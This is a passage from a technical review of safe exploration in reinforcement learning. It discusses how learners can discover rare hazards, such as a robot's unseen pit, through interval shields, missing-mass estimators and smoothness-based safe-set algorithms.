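The learner drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair from a simulator, and the intervals held with 95% confidence overall. At 20,000 samples per pair, the grid world required 22.5 million samples in total. In Pac-Man, the shield ignores the coins and tracks only the positions and directions of the agent and the ghost. This leaves 4,624 states to sample, whereas the coins alone can form up to 2²⁸ patterns.

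With few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the safety threshold, as in slippery Pac-Man. The version with unknown support also needed a minimum number of samples to learn the graph. Once both interval shields could be built, they met their thresholds in the tests, and their rewards approached those of the shield with the true probabilities as the number of samples increased. The shield based on plain frequencies often had high rewards but frequently missed the safety threshold with small and moderate samples.

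The safety figures come from 15 evaluation episodes, averaged over three random seeds. Whether that is enough depends on the threshold. Four of the six environments require only a 50% chance of a safe episode, and 12 safe episodes out of 15 are good evidence for that. Ordinary Pac-Man requires 95%. A policy that fails in 10% of episodes, twice the permitted rate, would still have a 21% chance of completing all 15 safely. Confirming 95% takes 59 safe episodes in a row, and confirming the 99% required in the medic version takes 299, but the three seeds together supply only 45. It takes fewer episodes to show that a policy is unsafe, since three unsafe episodes out of 15 already count against a 95% requirement. The tests are therefore better evidence that plain frequencies are unsafe than that the interval shields meet the strictest thresholds. The claim that the shields meet those thresholds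 rests mainly on the mathematical proof, which assumes that the learned intervals contain the true probabilities.

The proof still applies if the learner keeps every unseen successor in the model with a lower bound of zero. If a wrong p_min causes the learner to delete a real successor, the model no longer contains the true environment and the guarantee no longer holds. The experiments do not test this case, because the learner receives p_min as an input and none of the four shields uses a value that is deliberately too high.

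### Where could p_min come from?

In a simulated environment, the programmer can read p_min from the code. A failed move in the grid world leads to one of four other actions with equal probability, so the rarest slip has a probability of 2.5%. A physical robot has no such code, and although a manufacturer's failure statistics may give the rate of a known fault, they set no lower limit on the rates of unrecorded faults.

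The value of p_min also depends on how finely the model divides up the world. If the pit covers ten tiles and the robot is equally likely to land on each, the model has ten outcomes with a probability of 0.05% each instead of one with 0.5%. Adding detail can also raise p_min. For example, if the state includes moisture, the fall might have a probability of 5% on wet floors, and the robot would need 59 wet passes to observe it with 95% confidence. If one pass in ten is wet, that takes about 590 passes in total, nearly as many as the 598 needed by a robot that cannot sense moisture. The extra detail helps the robot avoid the pit later but does not help it find the pit much sooner.

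Another option is to guess p_min and keep lowering the guess. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) study agents that try to reach a target with the highest possible probability. They argue that p_min is usually unknown in reinforcement learning, so their algorithm starts with a guess of 50% and halves it at every stage. It also halves the permitted error probability at every stage, so that these probabilities have a finite sum.

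Within a stage, the algorithm handles unseen transitions with a method from *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019). It calculates a lower bound on the probability of each observed successor by subtracting the Hoeffding half-width from the successor's observed frequency. The remaining probability might belong to any state. The algorithm assumes that all of it leads to the target when calculating an upper bound on the chance of reaching the target, and that none of it does when calculating a lower bound.

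The same calculation can bound the risk of a fall if the "target" is the pit. After 300 trials, the lower bounds are 72.2% for moving ahead and 12.2% for staying put. That leaves up to a 15.7% chance of a fall in a single step, which the robot must allow for. The bound is loose, but it doesn't require anyone to list the pit as a possible outcome, and it would hold even if the map had no pit. So the learner can account for unseen outcomes without p_min. The algorithm instead uses p_min to decide whether the agent is stuck in a loop. If the agent keeps circling among the same states, it tries each action there ln δ / ln(1 − p_min) times before concluding there is no way out.

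If the true p_min is 0.5%, the guess becomes small enough at stage 8, when it reaches 1/256, or about 0.39%. From then on, the confidence stated for each stage is valid. Palasamudram and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the algorithm eventually produces only optimal policies. But a learner that does not know p_min cannot tell when its guess has become small enough, so it cannot use this result to determine when to start relying on its model.

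The proof also requires an enormous number of runs. Its lower bound on the chance that a single run includes the rarest transition is (μ · p/|A|)^|S|, where μ is the share of random actions, p the current guess, |A| the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With ten states, four actions, μ = 50% and p = 1%, the bound is about 10⁻²⁹.

In practice, the algorithm found good policies much sooner. Palasamudram and colleagues ran a version with practical adjustments ten times on each of nine standard benchmarks, and the quality of the policies typically settled at stage 2, when the guess for p_min is still 25%. On the one benchmark they describe in detail, the upper and lower bounds only began to converge around stage 16. An agent can pick the best action before it knows all the outcomes, provided that the missing ones would not change its choice. This offers little reassurance for a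 safe learner, since a rare fall is the kind of outcome that would change its choice.

### Estimating what the sample has missed

Without p_min, a learner can still try to estimate the total probability of all outcomes that do not appear in its sample. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) calls this total the missing mass. For the robot with 300 clean trials, the missing mass is 0.5%, the probability of the fall. The robot cannot calculate it directly because it does not know which outcomes are missing or how likely they are.

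The best-known estimate of the probability that the next trial produces an unseen outcome goes back to the wartime codebreaking of I. J. Good and Alan Turing. It is the number of outcomes that occurred exactly once, divided by the number of trials. This works because, if one trial is removed from the record, its outcome is missing from the rest only if it occurred exactly once. The estimate is therefore the fraction of trials whose outcome would have been new given all the others.

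The robot's record contains two outcomes, one with 240 occurrences and the other with 60. Neither occurred just once, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero, the same answer that the plain frequencies gave. Its behaviour over many robots is stranger:

| Falls in 300 trials | Probability | True missing mass | Good–Turing estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 0.5% | 0 |
| Exactly one | 34% | 0 | 0.33% |
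| Two or more | 44% | 0 | 0 |

Averaged across all robots, the missing mass and the Good–Turing estimate are almost equal, at about 0.11%. But the estimate is zero for robots that have missed the pit and positive for those that have just found it. Good–Turing works well when there are many rare outcomes, some seen once and others not at all. With only one rare hazard, it has nothing to count until that hazard has occurred.

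A confidence bound is more useful here. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, show that with probability at least 1 − δ, the missing mass is at most the Good–Turing estimate plus

(1 + √2) · √( ln(4/δ) / n )

For 300 trials and δ = 5%, the bound is 29%, whatever the number of possible outcomes and their probabilities. The robot can therefore no longer treat the estimate of zero as a sign of safety. But 29% is a very weak limit, and reducing it to 1% would take about 255,000 trials. An older bound that Rajaraman and colleagues quote is 341% for the same data, which rules out nothing because no probability exceeds 100%. A designer who names "ahead" and "stay put" beforehand gets an upper limit of 1.22% from the same 300 trials. The general bound is therefore mainly useful when an action has too many ordinary outcomes to name them all, as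 when a robot arm knocks over a box of screws.

A better estimator would not help much. Rajaraman and colleagues show that the worst-case average squared error is about 0.62/n for Good–Turing and at least about 0.25/n for any estimator. For 300 trials, ignoring smaller terms, these correspond to typical errors of 4.5 and 2.9 percentage points, several times the fall rate that the robot is trying to detect. In *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, Lee and Böhme (2024) use a genetic algorithm to search for an estimator that suits the sample at hand. In their tests, its squared error was about 80% of Good–Turing's, so its typical error was about 11% smaller. They also derive an estimator with almost no bias that uses the outcomes seen twice, three times and so on. On the robot's record, it gives practically zero too, because outcomes seen 60 or 240 times get almost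 no weight.

Outcomes the learner has seen only a few times can also be a problem. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, propose measuring the total probability of all states with fewer than τ observations. For τ = 1 this is the missing mass. With τ = 5, they report a blind-spot mass of about 95% both for data from wearable motion sensors and for the diagnoses in 275 hospital admissions. They present the measure as an application of Good–Turing, but in these experiments they use each state's observed frequency as its probability, so a state that never occurs adds nothing to the total. The 95% therefore describes how thinly the data cover the states that do occur, and the same calculation would again give zero for the robot's pit. Pal and colleagues also suggest weighting each state by the harm it could cause, but someone would have to supply that weight for an unseen state,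 so the missing-label problem remains.

### Data from one long run

The estimates above assume independent trials, but a robot that moves around collects one long sequence in which each state depends on the one before. This dependence matters only for some questions.

The dependence does little harm when the robot is learning what "forward" can do on one particular tile. In an MDP, every "forward" from that tile is an independent draw from the same distribution, so the 300 trials can come from 300 separate visits during one long run. The robot only has to fix the number of trials in advance or use confidence sequences.

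Good–Turing can badly underestimate how much of the world a robot has never visited. *Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) explains this with a process that usually stays where it is. For example, a robot in a building with 1,000 rooms might stay in its room with probability 99% at each step and otherwise go to a random room. After 1,000 steps it has seen about 11 rooms and missed nearly 99% of the building. Good–Turing bases its estimate on the rooms that appear exactly once, and there are very few of these because the robot has spent many consecutive steps in most of the rooms it visited. The estimate is therefore at most 1% on average.

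For each step, the method leaves out a whole window of neighbouring steps, rather than a single observation, and checks whether that step's state occurs anywhere outside the window. The window must be longer than the mixing time, which is roughly how long it takes for the starting point to stop affecting the state of the process. The average squared error is then proportional to the mixing time divided by the number of steps, apart from a logarithmic factor. If the robot's mixing time is 100 steps, 30,000 steps are worth about as much as 300 independent observations.

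This remedy is of limited use for accidents. Pananjady and colleagues assume that the process can keep returning to all its states, but a robot's run ends the first time it falls into a pit it cannot get out of. Their estimate also assumes fixed probabilities, so it applies only while the robot keeps the same policy. If a new policy sends the robot into another wing of the building, the old estimate no longer describes what the robot is likely to encounter.

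### Choosing where to search

A learner that can choose its trials should run them where undiscovered hazards are most likely. Bubeck and colleagues studied this problem because it arises in power grid security. Grid operators have a list of credible disturbances, often more than 100,000, and want to know which could make the grid collapse. They can simulate disturbances, but they have only some tens of minutes, which is too little time to simulate them all. Engineers therefore sample disturbances from a probability distribution that favours those likely to be dangerous. A single distribution tends to produce the same few repeatedly, so Bubeck and colleagues suggest using several, each based on different engineering choices.

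Their algorithm, Good-UCB, decides which distribution to draw from next. It gives each one the score

R + C · √( ln(4t) / n )

where n is the number of draws from that distribution so far, t is the number of the current draw and C is a constant that the user sets. R is a Good–Turing estimate of the dangerous items still to be found there. It counts the dangerous items that this distribution has produced exactly once and no other distribution has produced, and divides by n. The second term is larger for distributions with few draws, so the algorithm does not abandon one after a short unlucky streak.

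Suppose source A has produced 12 such items in 100 draws, while source B has produced none in 10. With C = 0.5, A scores 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.24 and B scores 0 + 0.39 = 0.39, so the algorithm draws next from B. If B keeps producing nothing new, its score falls and the algorithm returns to A.

Good-UCB can have a large advantage over taking turns. In one simulated example, seven sources contain equally many items, and the share that is dangerous halves from each source to the next, from 51.2% down to 0.8%. The goal is to reduce the undiscovered dangerous items to at most 0.8% of every source. According to the paper's formulas for very large sources, taking turns needs twice as many draws as an ideal strategy that knows where the undiscovered items are, while Good-UCB matches the ideal strategy in the limit. This result assumes that no item appears in more than one source and that every item in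 a source is equally likely to be drawn. In a harder simulation without these assumptions, Good-UCB still found items faster than taking turns but fell clearly behind the ideal strategy. Both simulations are artificial, and the second searches for prime numbers, so they do not show how well the method works on a real grid.

For the robot, the sources could be different test conditions, such as wet floors, heavy loads or poor light. Good-UCB would direct more tests to the conditions that keep producing new kinds of accident. It needs a way to check whether an item is dangerous, which the grid simulation provides, and drawing a dangerous item must have no worse consequences than drawing a harmless one. A learner in the field may not meet these requirements.

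### Actions and states outside the model

In their work on MDPs with unawareness, Halpern and colleagues study a related problem in which the agent does not know all its actions. The agent can spend a step exploring, which may reveal a new action. Let D(t) be the probability that the t-th attempt reveals the last undiscovered action if all earlier attempts have failed. The agent can learn to behave almost optimally if the sum D(1) + D(2) + D(3) + … is infinite. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no algorithm can guarantee this behaviour.

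The agent's chance of never finding the action is the product of all the factors 1 − D(t). This product is zero when the sum of the D(t) is infinite and positive when the sum is finite, which explains the condition. If D(t) = 1/(t + 1), the chance that the agent still hasn't found the action after T attempts is 1/(T + 1), which shrinks to zero as T grows. If D(t) = 1/(t + 1)², D(t) shrinks so quickly that the agent has a 50% chance of never finding the action, however long it explores.

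The theorem concerns new actions, but the same arithmetic applies to a state that is missing from the map. A robot that keeps taking "forward" has a 0.5% chance of discovering the pit each time. The sum of these chances is infinite, so the robot will eventually find the pit, after 200 attempts on average. If it grows more cautious and takes "forward" with probability 1/(t + 1)² at its t-th opportunity, the sum is finite and it will probably never find the pit. Random exploration at a fixed rate, such as the 5% that Brorholt and colleagues use, keeps the sum infinite.

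A reward-seeking agent benefits when its exploration probabilities sum to infinity, because one useful discovery can raise its reward for the rest of its life. The same condition means that a safe learner will eventually have an accident with probability 1. A robot that never goes near a tile again does not need to learn that there is a pit there, unless the only route to its goal crosses that tile.

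### The price of observing a fall

Finding a rarer hazard takes more trials but about the same number of accidents. If a robot falls in 0.5% of trials, it needs 598 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, and it falls about three times on average if it completes them all. At a rate of 0.05%, it needs 5,990 trials and again falls about three times on average. The robot can avoid the later falls by stopping after the first, which is enough to add falling to its model as a possible outcome. Estimating the rate requires more falls, because the relative error is about one divided by the square root of the number of falls. An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 falls, however rare they are.

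If the evidence consists of a robot's own trials with real consequences, the robot must fall to discover that it can fall, whatever statistical method it uses. Better methods only reduce the number of trials it needs before it can stop looking for hazards. Discovery becomes less harmful only if the data can include falls without the robot having real accidents.

A learner can simulate the trials, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do for every state-action pair. Simulated falls are harmless, but the robot can discover the pit this way only if the simulator can produce the fall. A learner can also use records of past accidents, but the worst ones may be missing. If a robot sends its log at the end of each run and a fall destroys the robot, the collected logs will contain only runs without falls, and a larger fleet will just produce more of them. A third option is to make the fall recoverable,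 for example with a net over the pit. Each fall then delays the robot, and the trials remain valid as long as the net does not change how often the robot falls.

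## Can a hazard be recognised before the learner enters it?

A robot could avoid even its first fall if it could use its measurements on safe tiles to infer something about the tiles it has not entered yet.

If nothing a robot observes beforehand distinguishes a pit from solid floor, a robot that must never enter a pit cannot explore at all. Suppose two buildings have the same floor except for one unvisited tile, which is solid in the first building and a pit in the second. Until the robot steps on that tile, its records are the same in both buildings, so any rule for choosing actions is equally likely to send it there in either one. A rule that never enters the pit in the second building therefore never enters the solid tile in the first. The same argument applies to every other unvisited tile, so the robot never leaves the area where it started.

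In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) say that a learner cannot ensure that every state it visits is safe without prior knowledge, for example if safety can change abruptly from one state to the next. They therefore assume that similar states are similarly safe. Other methods assume instead that actions have similar effects in similar states.

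### Why a safe zone stops growing

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) proves a theorem showing that a link is needed. In its setting, each action has exactly one successor, but the learner does not know which. The learner starts with an uncertain model, which lists the possible successors of each state-action pair. Each list may include extra states but must contain the true successor. The learner also has a constraint function, which indicates whether each state is safe. In the terms used for the robot, the safety labels are complete and some transitions are unknown.

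The learner may act only inside a feasible zone, which is a set of state-action pairs. Every state in the zone satisfies the constraint, and every possible successor of a pair in the zone is a state with at least one action in the zone. A learner that stays in the zone can therefore continue safely forever, whichever possible successor is the true one.

Suppose the zone is the largest that the current model allows. Any attempt to add more safe states and actions then fails because at least one added state-action pair has a possible successor outside the enlarged zone. To expand the zone, the learner must rule out a possible successor of some pair outside it. The learner can collect data only inside the zone, so the zone can grow only if those data narrow down what can happen outside.

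Yang and colleagues conclude that the environment must have some form of continuity, although the proof requires only some rule that carries information across the boundary. Continuity is the most common choice, and they use Lipschitz continuity. A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most L · d. Here the input is a state-action pair and the output is the next state.

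### Safe equilibrium exploration

Their algorithm, safe equilibrium exploration, repeats three steps:

1. Compute the largest feasible zone under the current model.
2. Explore that zone completely, and replace the list of possible successors for each pair in it with the one successor observed.
3. Delete every possible successor outside the zone that would violate the Lipschitz condition.

For the first step, the algorithm gives each pair of a state x and an action u an urgency score G. The score is 1 if x violates the constraint. Otherwise it is

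G(x, u) = γ · max over x′ of min over u′ of G(x′, u′)

where x′ runs over the possible successors, u′ over the actions available there, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. A pair that could lead to a violation after N steps in the worst case has the score γᴺ, and a pair that never leads to one has the score zero. The pairs with score zero form the largest feasible zone. As in an interval MDP, an adversary picks the worst case, but here it picks the successor outright and probabilities play no part.

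The third step uses observed outcomes to rule out possible outcomes of untried actions. Suppose the robot has observed that "forward" on tile 3 leads to tile 4. It has not tried "forward" on tile 4, where the model allows any tile from 3 to 7, and tile 6 is a pit. The two state-action pairs are one tile apart, so with L = 1.5 their successors can be at most 1.5 tiles apart. The algorithm therefore deletes tiles 6 and 7 and keeps 3, 4 and 5. If the robot can stay safe on those three tiles, the algorithm adds "forward" on tile 4 to the zone. With L = 2, the pit remains on the list and the action stays outside the zone.

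Yang and colleagues show that deleting every successor that no Lipschitz function could produce amounts to solving the clique problem, which has no known fast algorithm. They use a simpler test that compares pairs two at a time. It can leave too many successors on the list, but it never deletes one that the exact method would keep. The algorithm stops when neither the zone nor the model changes any more, a state they call the equilibrium.

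They tested it on three simulated control tasks with no constraint violations, and compared the final zone with the largest one that a learner with the true model could find:

- In the double integrator, an object whose acceleration the agent controls must stay within limits on position and velocity. The algorithm found 100% of the largest zone in eight rounds.
- With a pendulum, it found 52.05% in 14 rounds.
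- With a unicycle that must steer around an obstacle, it found 95.78% in ten rounds.

The pendulum result may mean that no safe explorer can reach the rest of the zone under these assumptions, or that the simpler deletion test left too much uncertainty. Yang and colleagues do not determine which explanation is correct.

The results depend heavily on the smoothness constant, L. In the double integrator, the true constant is 1.73. Raising the assumed value to 1.90 did not change the final zone, but raising it to 2.00 cut the share found from 100% to 1.08%. The states there are points on a grid of whole numbers, so at L = 2 the deletion test probably no longer removes successors two cells away, just as it failed to remove the pit in the robot's example. The algorithm also began with exact knowledge of the dynamics in a small region around the centre, and without that region it found only 0.04%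 of the zone.

In practice, the true constant may be unknown. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a value that is too high and lowering it until exploration makes progress, but never below the true value. As with a guessed p_min, the learner can't tell when to stop lowering the value. They also describe estimating the constant from the steepest changes in an existing dataset. That works only if the dataset contains changes about as steep as the steepest in the environment, or if the statistical method extrapolates correctly from gentler ones.

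In all three tasks, the starting model was a set of states centred on the true successor, so it was guaranteed to contain that successor. The experiments therefore show how far a zone can grow when the assumptions hold, but not what happens when they fail. Yang and colleagues note that a wrong model can still be safe if its worst case is at least as bad as what really happens.

The algorithm assumes that each action has only one successor, which is false in the running example. When the robot takes "forward" once, it moves ahead with probability 80%. If it does, the algorithm replaces the whole list of possible successors with "ahead" and so deletes the pit after a single trial. A learner that allowed for chance, with a p_min of 0.5%, needed 598 clean trials to delete the pit.

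### Measuring danger on neighbouring tiles

SafeMDP, the algorithm of Turchetta and colleagues, assumes that the learner knows exactly where each action leads but not which states are safe. Each state has a hidden safety value, which the learner can measure with some error when it is in that state, and a state is safe if its value meets a known threshold. The learner therefore needs a sensor reading related to danger, but not a list of dangerous states.

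Suppose the robot can measure how many centimetres the tile beneath it lies below floor level, and that any tile deeper than 10 cm damages it. The designer assumes that depth changes by at most 4 cm from one tile to the next, so L = 4. The robot can classify an unvisited tile s as safe if it has a tile s′ nearby with

u(s′) + L · d(s, s′) ≤ 10

where u(s′) is an upper confidence bound on the depth of s′ and d is the distance in tiles. (Turchetta and colleagues use the opposite sign, with high values being safe.) On tile 0, the robot measures 1 cm with an error of at most 1 cm, so u = 2. The bound is 6 cm for tile 1, 10 cm for tile 2 and 14 cm for tile 3. The robot may enter the first two without ever having seen them.

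The robot moves to tile 2 and measures 5 cm, which gives u = 6 and a bound of exactly 10 cm for tile 3. On tile 3 it measures 8 cm. The bound for tile 4 is then 9 + 4 = 13 cm, and even a perfect measurement would only reduce it to 12 cm. The robot will therefore never enter tile 4, even if the tile is really 9 cm deep and safe.

After the first measurement, the robot could have gone to tile 1 or tile 2. SafeMDP chooses among expanders, which are safe states where a favourable measurement would certify at least one new state as safe. Tile 0 isn't an expander, because even a depth of 0 cm would certify only tiles 1 and 2 again. Measuring tile 1 or tile 2 could certify tile 3. SafeMDP picks the expander with the widest confidence interval. If the intervals come from the same Lipschitz rule, tile 1 lies between −4 and 6 cm and tile 2 between −8 and 10 cm, so the robot goes to tile 2.

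SafeMDP itself derives the intervals from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. A kernel specifies how strongly the values at two states are related, usually as a function of the distance between them. From the measurements, the process gives a mean and a standard deviation for every state. The standard deviation is small near measured states and grows with distance from them. The confidence interval is the mean plus or minus √β standard deviations. The algorithm never widens this interval as it gathers data, so its safe set never shrinks.

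Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeMDP never enters an unsafe state and eventually finds the whole region that it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. The proof requires a very large β, which includes the term

300 · γₜ · log³(t/δ)

where t is the number of measurements and γₜ is the most information that t measurements can provide. With one measurement, δ = 5% and γₜ = 1, this term is already about 8,000, which makes the interval about 90 standard deviations wide in each direction. In their experiment, they set β to 2, or 1.4 standard deviations. A normally distributed value lies beyond that limit on the dangerous side about 8% of the time. The experiment therefore supports the method but does not test the guarantee.

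### A way back

A safe state can still trap the learner if there is no safe way out of it. SafeMDP therefore adds a state to its safe set only if the learner can reach it from the existing set and return through states already classified as safe.

The experiment shows why all these conditions are needed. Turchetta and colleagues simulated a rover on a 120 × 70 m map of real Martian terrain, where the safety of a move depended on the height difference. The rover could drive down into a crater but could not climb out again. A version without the return condition quickly got stuck. A version that required a way back but ignored the safety threshold drove over the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move. Random exploration also failed. Without the search for expanders, the rover stayed safe but explored only a small part of the terrain. The full algorithm covered over 80% of the safely reachable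 area in the same 525 rounds, without an unsafe move.

An earlier paper, Moldovan and Abbeel's *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), also requires a way back. It restricts the agent to policies that let it recover from any state it visits. This definition of safety needs no labels, since a pit counts as dangerous if the robot cannot get out. However, it misses any hazard that does damage but lets the robot continue. According to Turchetta and colleagues, the method has to solve a large optimisation problem at every step, which is demanding even for small environments. The 2012 paper's Mars experiment used squares 20 m wide, while Turchetta and colleagues used 1 m squares.

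*Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape* (Bossens and Bishop, 2022) presents E4, an algorithm with separate policies for collecting reward in states it knows well, discovering unknown states and escaping back to known ones. E4 computes each policy for the worst environment consistent with its data and prior assumptions, and it defines safety as keeping an expected cost below a limit. When a robot enters an unfamiliar room, the worst case depends on what the designer thinks could happen there. If the designer's assumptions leave out a pit, the escape policy may lead the robot into it.

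### When moves go wrong at random

Random outcomes complicate the way back. A rover that aims for a safe square may skid onto another one, from which it needs a different route home. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, extend the approach to such cases. Their method knows the probability distribution of each action's successors and estimates the unknown safety value with a Gaussian process. In a world with finitely many states, it applies three tests:

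- The upper confidence bound on the state's danger must be below the threshold.
- From the state, the agent must be able to get back to the existing safe set with probability 1, whatever random deviations occur along the way.
- Every state where the agent could land when it aims for this one must pass the first two tests.

These tests reject any action that has even a small chance of taking the robot out of the safe states. If the distribution for "forward" includes the 0.5% chance of falling, the robot stays within the safe states with probability 99.5% rather than the required 100%, and the method bans the action. If the designer has left the pit out of the distribution, the tests do not prevent the robot from taking "forward", because the method can discover danger only in successors it already knows about.

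Shinde and colleagues ran 80 trials across eight simulated landscapes with hazards such as craters. The robot made its intended move 35% of the time and otherwise ended up on one of two diagonal squares. With their method, it reached the goal in all 80 trials without a violation. With an earlier method that ignores randomness, plus an added check of the next intended state, it entered an unsafe state in 65% of trials. If the 80 trials counted as independent, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the new method's violation rate would extend up to 4.5%. The rate on new terrain is less certain than that because the trials covered only eight landscapes.

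In a continuous world, the second test becomes hard to compute, so Shinde and colleagues drop it and no longer guarantee a safe return. They also estimate how dangerous the landing area is as a whole instead of checking every landing point. In tests of 425 runs per method, 6.82% of runs with their method ended in a violation, compared with 49.8% for the method that ignores randomness. They attribute the remaining violations mainly to badly chosen Gaussian process settings. A variant that lowers its safety margin whenever it gets stuck reached the goal in 88.47% of runs instead of 70.35%, but violations rose to 9.88%.

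They also tested a robot arm that must push its way past containers without tipping them too far. The containers look the same but differ in mass and balance, so the arm has to learn by touch which ones it can move. In 55 simulated trials, the earlier method tipped a container too far in 50.90% of cases and the new method in 3.64%. When the new method was set to assume slightly more randomness, it tipped none too far but reached the goal less often. They also demonstrated the new method on a real arm, using crisp tubes weighted with stones and foam.

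### A faster estimator

Gaussian processes become slow as data accumulate, because the standard computation grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace the Gaussian process with the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a weighted average of nearby measurements. Each new measurement affects only the states within a fixed distance λ, so the computation per update does not grow with the amount of data. Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, otherwise resembles SafeMDP. It is given the deterministic transitions and a safe starting set, which it expands using a Lipschitz bound, and it requires that the agent be able to return from any state it enters. Once it has explored enough, it switches to collecting reward.

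Averaging can introduce an error that more data do not remove, because measurements from a distance of up to λ can differ from the true value by up to L · λ. In Murali and colleagues' first experiment, on a 20 × 20 grid, L is 0.08 and λ is 1. By their formula, the interval's half-width is 0.33 after one nearby measurement, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after 100, but it can never fall below 0.08. They acknowledge that the method is more cautious and needs more rounds of exploration than the rival method.

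Murali and colleagues compared their method with SNO-MDP, a successor of SafeMDP that also uses Gaussian processes, on a 40 × 40 grid of Martian terrain. Their method explored the terrain in 0.79 seconds of computing time with no violations, while SNO-MDP took 10.73 seconds and had one violation. The speed advantage is plausible given how the estimator works. The number of safe states is harder to interpret because they report 1,979 certified states for their method and 674 for SNO-MDP, but the grid has only 1,600 cells, and they say a sixth of these are unsafe. They do not explain the discrepancy.

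They also used the same settings for the Mars terrain as for the artificial grid, including L = 0.08. The proof of safety holds only if the terrain satisfies that limit, and they do not report whether the real terrain does.

### Analogies and optimism

Two tiles at opposite ends of a building may behave alike because they have the same surface, while neighbouring tiles may differ. In *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2021), Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter have the designer specify which state-action pairs are analogous and how much their outcomes can differ. Their algorithm, analogous safe-state exploration, learns unknown and random dynamics from pairs it is already allowed to try, and uses the analogies to judge pairs it has not tried. As Yang and colleagues require, it uses information from inside the safe set to draw conclusions about what lies outside, but the two places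 need not be close together.

Suppose the robot completes its 300 trials without a fall on a carpeted tile, which puts an upper limit of 1.22% on the fall rate there. If the designer guarantees that the fall rate on another carpeted tile differs by at most 1 percentage point, the limit for that tile is 2.22% before the robot has been there. Evidence from a fall would transfer in the same way, so the robot could learn from a single fall that every carpeted tile may be dangerous. But if one carpet covers a hole, that tile isn't like the others, and the robot will wrongly treat its record elsewhere as evidence that the tile is safe.

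*ActSafe* (Yarden As and colleagues, 2024) learns a probabilistic model of the dynamics, which leaves a range of plausible environments. It accepts a policy only if the policy's expected safety cost stays below a limit in the worst of these environments. Among the acceptable policies, it favours those that could provide the most information about the dynamics or that could earn the most reward in the most favourable plausible environment.

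For example, route A has a plausible risk of 1% to 3% and reward of 6 to 9. Route B has a risk of 0% to 4% and a reward of 7 to 8, while route C has a risk of 1% to 8% and a reward of up to 20. With a risk limit of 5%, pessimism about risk rules out C, and optimism about reward then favours A over B. An optimistic shield would have allowed C. But the pessimism covers only environments within the model's range, so if none of them includes a fall, the worst plausible risk is zero.

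The methods that start from a safe set divide the work between designer and learner as follows:

| Method | Dynamics | Support | Safety labels | Initial safe set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe equilibrium exploration | Learned, assuming one successor per action and a smoothness constant | Designer lists candidates, data shorten the list | Designer supplies them | Computed from the starting model |
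| SafeMDP and CoLSafe-MDP | Designer supplies them, one successor per action | Designer supplies it | Inferred from measured safety values | Designer supplies it |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer | Designer supplies the probabilities | Designer supplies it | Inferred from measured safety values | Designer supplies it |
| Analogous safe-state exploration | Learned, using the designer's analogies | Learned, using the designer's analogies | Designer supplies them | Designer supplies it |
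| ActSafe | Learned, assuming smoothness and random noise | Follows from the model and its noise | Designer supplies a cost and a limit | Designer supplies safe policies |

Each of these methods starts with the safety labels or the dynamics. Some are given the dynamics and infer which states are dangerous, while others are given a definition of danger and learn where actions lead. A robot that lacks both would have to infer the effects of its actions and the danger of the resulting states at once.

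### A pit in a flat floor

All the methods that rely on smoothness have trouble with a hazard that begins abruptly. Suppose the floor is flat except for tile 1, which is a pit 100 cm deep with vertical sides. On tile 0 the robot again measures a depth of 1 cm and gets an upper bound of 2 cm. With L = 4, it calculates that tile 1 is at most 6 cm deep, classifies it as safe and drives in.

A larger L doesn't solve the problem. The robot can enter a neighbouring tile only if 2 + L is at most 10, so L can be at most 8. But the depth changes by 99 cm between tile 0 and the pit, so any L large enough to allow for the pit keeps the robot where it is.

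A Gaussian process has the same problem, but it is harder to see. The lengthscale determines how far away a measurement is still informative. Suppose the model uses a radial basis function kernel, a common choice, with a mean depth of 0 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm before any data. If the lengthscale is three tiles, an exact measurement of 1 cm on tile 0 gives tile 1 an expected depth of 0.9 cm and a standard deviation of 3.2 cm. The upper bound at two standard deviations is 7.4 cm, so the robot may enter. The pit's true depth is about 31 standard deviations from the expected value, so the model gives it almost no probability. With a lengthscale of one tile, the upper bound is 16.5 cm and the robot may not enter.

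The robot cannot detect the mistake from data on the flat part of the floor, because those data fit a smooth floor perfectly. If it adjusts the lengthscale to fit them, it will tend to choose a longer one and become more confident. The stated probability of staying safe does not cover this error either, because it holds only if the smoothness assumption is correct, just as the confidence from clean trials depends on the assumed p_min.

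The experiments confirm that someone has to choose these settings with care. Turchetta and colleagues had to tune theirs for the Mars map to make exploration both safe and productive. Shinde and colleagues obtained some of their lengthscales by sampling the test landscapes densely beforehand, which a robot in unknown terrain cannot do. They warn that too long a lengthscale can lead to unsafe actions and too short a lengthscale makes the robot overcautious.

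Smoothness is a reasonable assumption when a measurable quantity changes gradually before the damage starts. If the floor sloped down towards the pit by 4 cm per tile, the robot would stop well before the bottom. Martian terrain often slopes gradually like this, at least at the scale of the map. When the obvious quantity doesn't change gradually, the designer can sometimes find another that does. A container's tipping angle stays at zero until the arm touches it, so Shinde and colleagues added a term to the safety value that rises as the arm approaches a container. This gave the Gaussian process a gradual change to learn from, but it was possible only because the arm could detect where the containers were.

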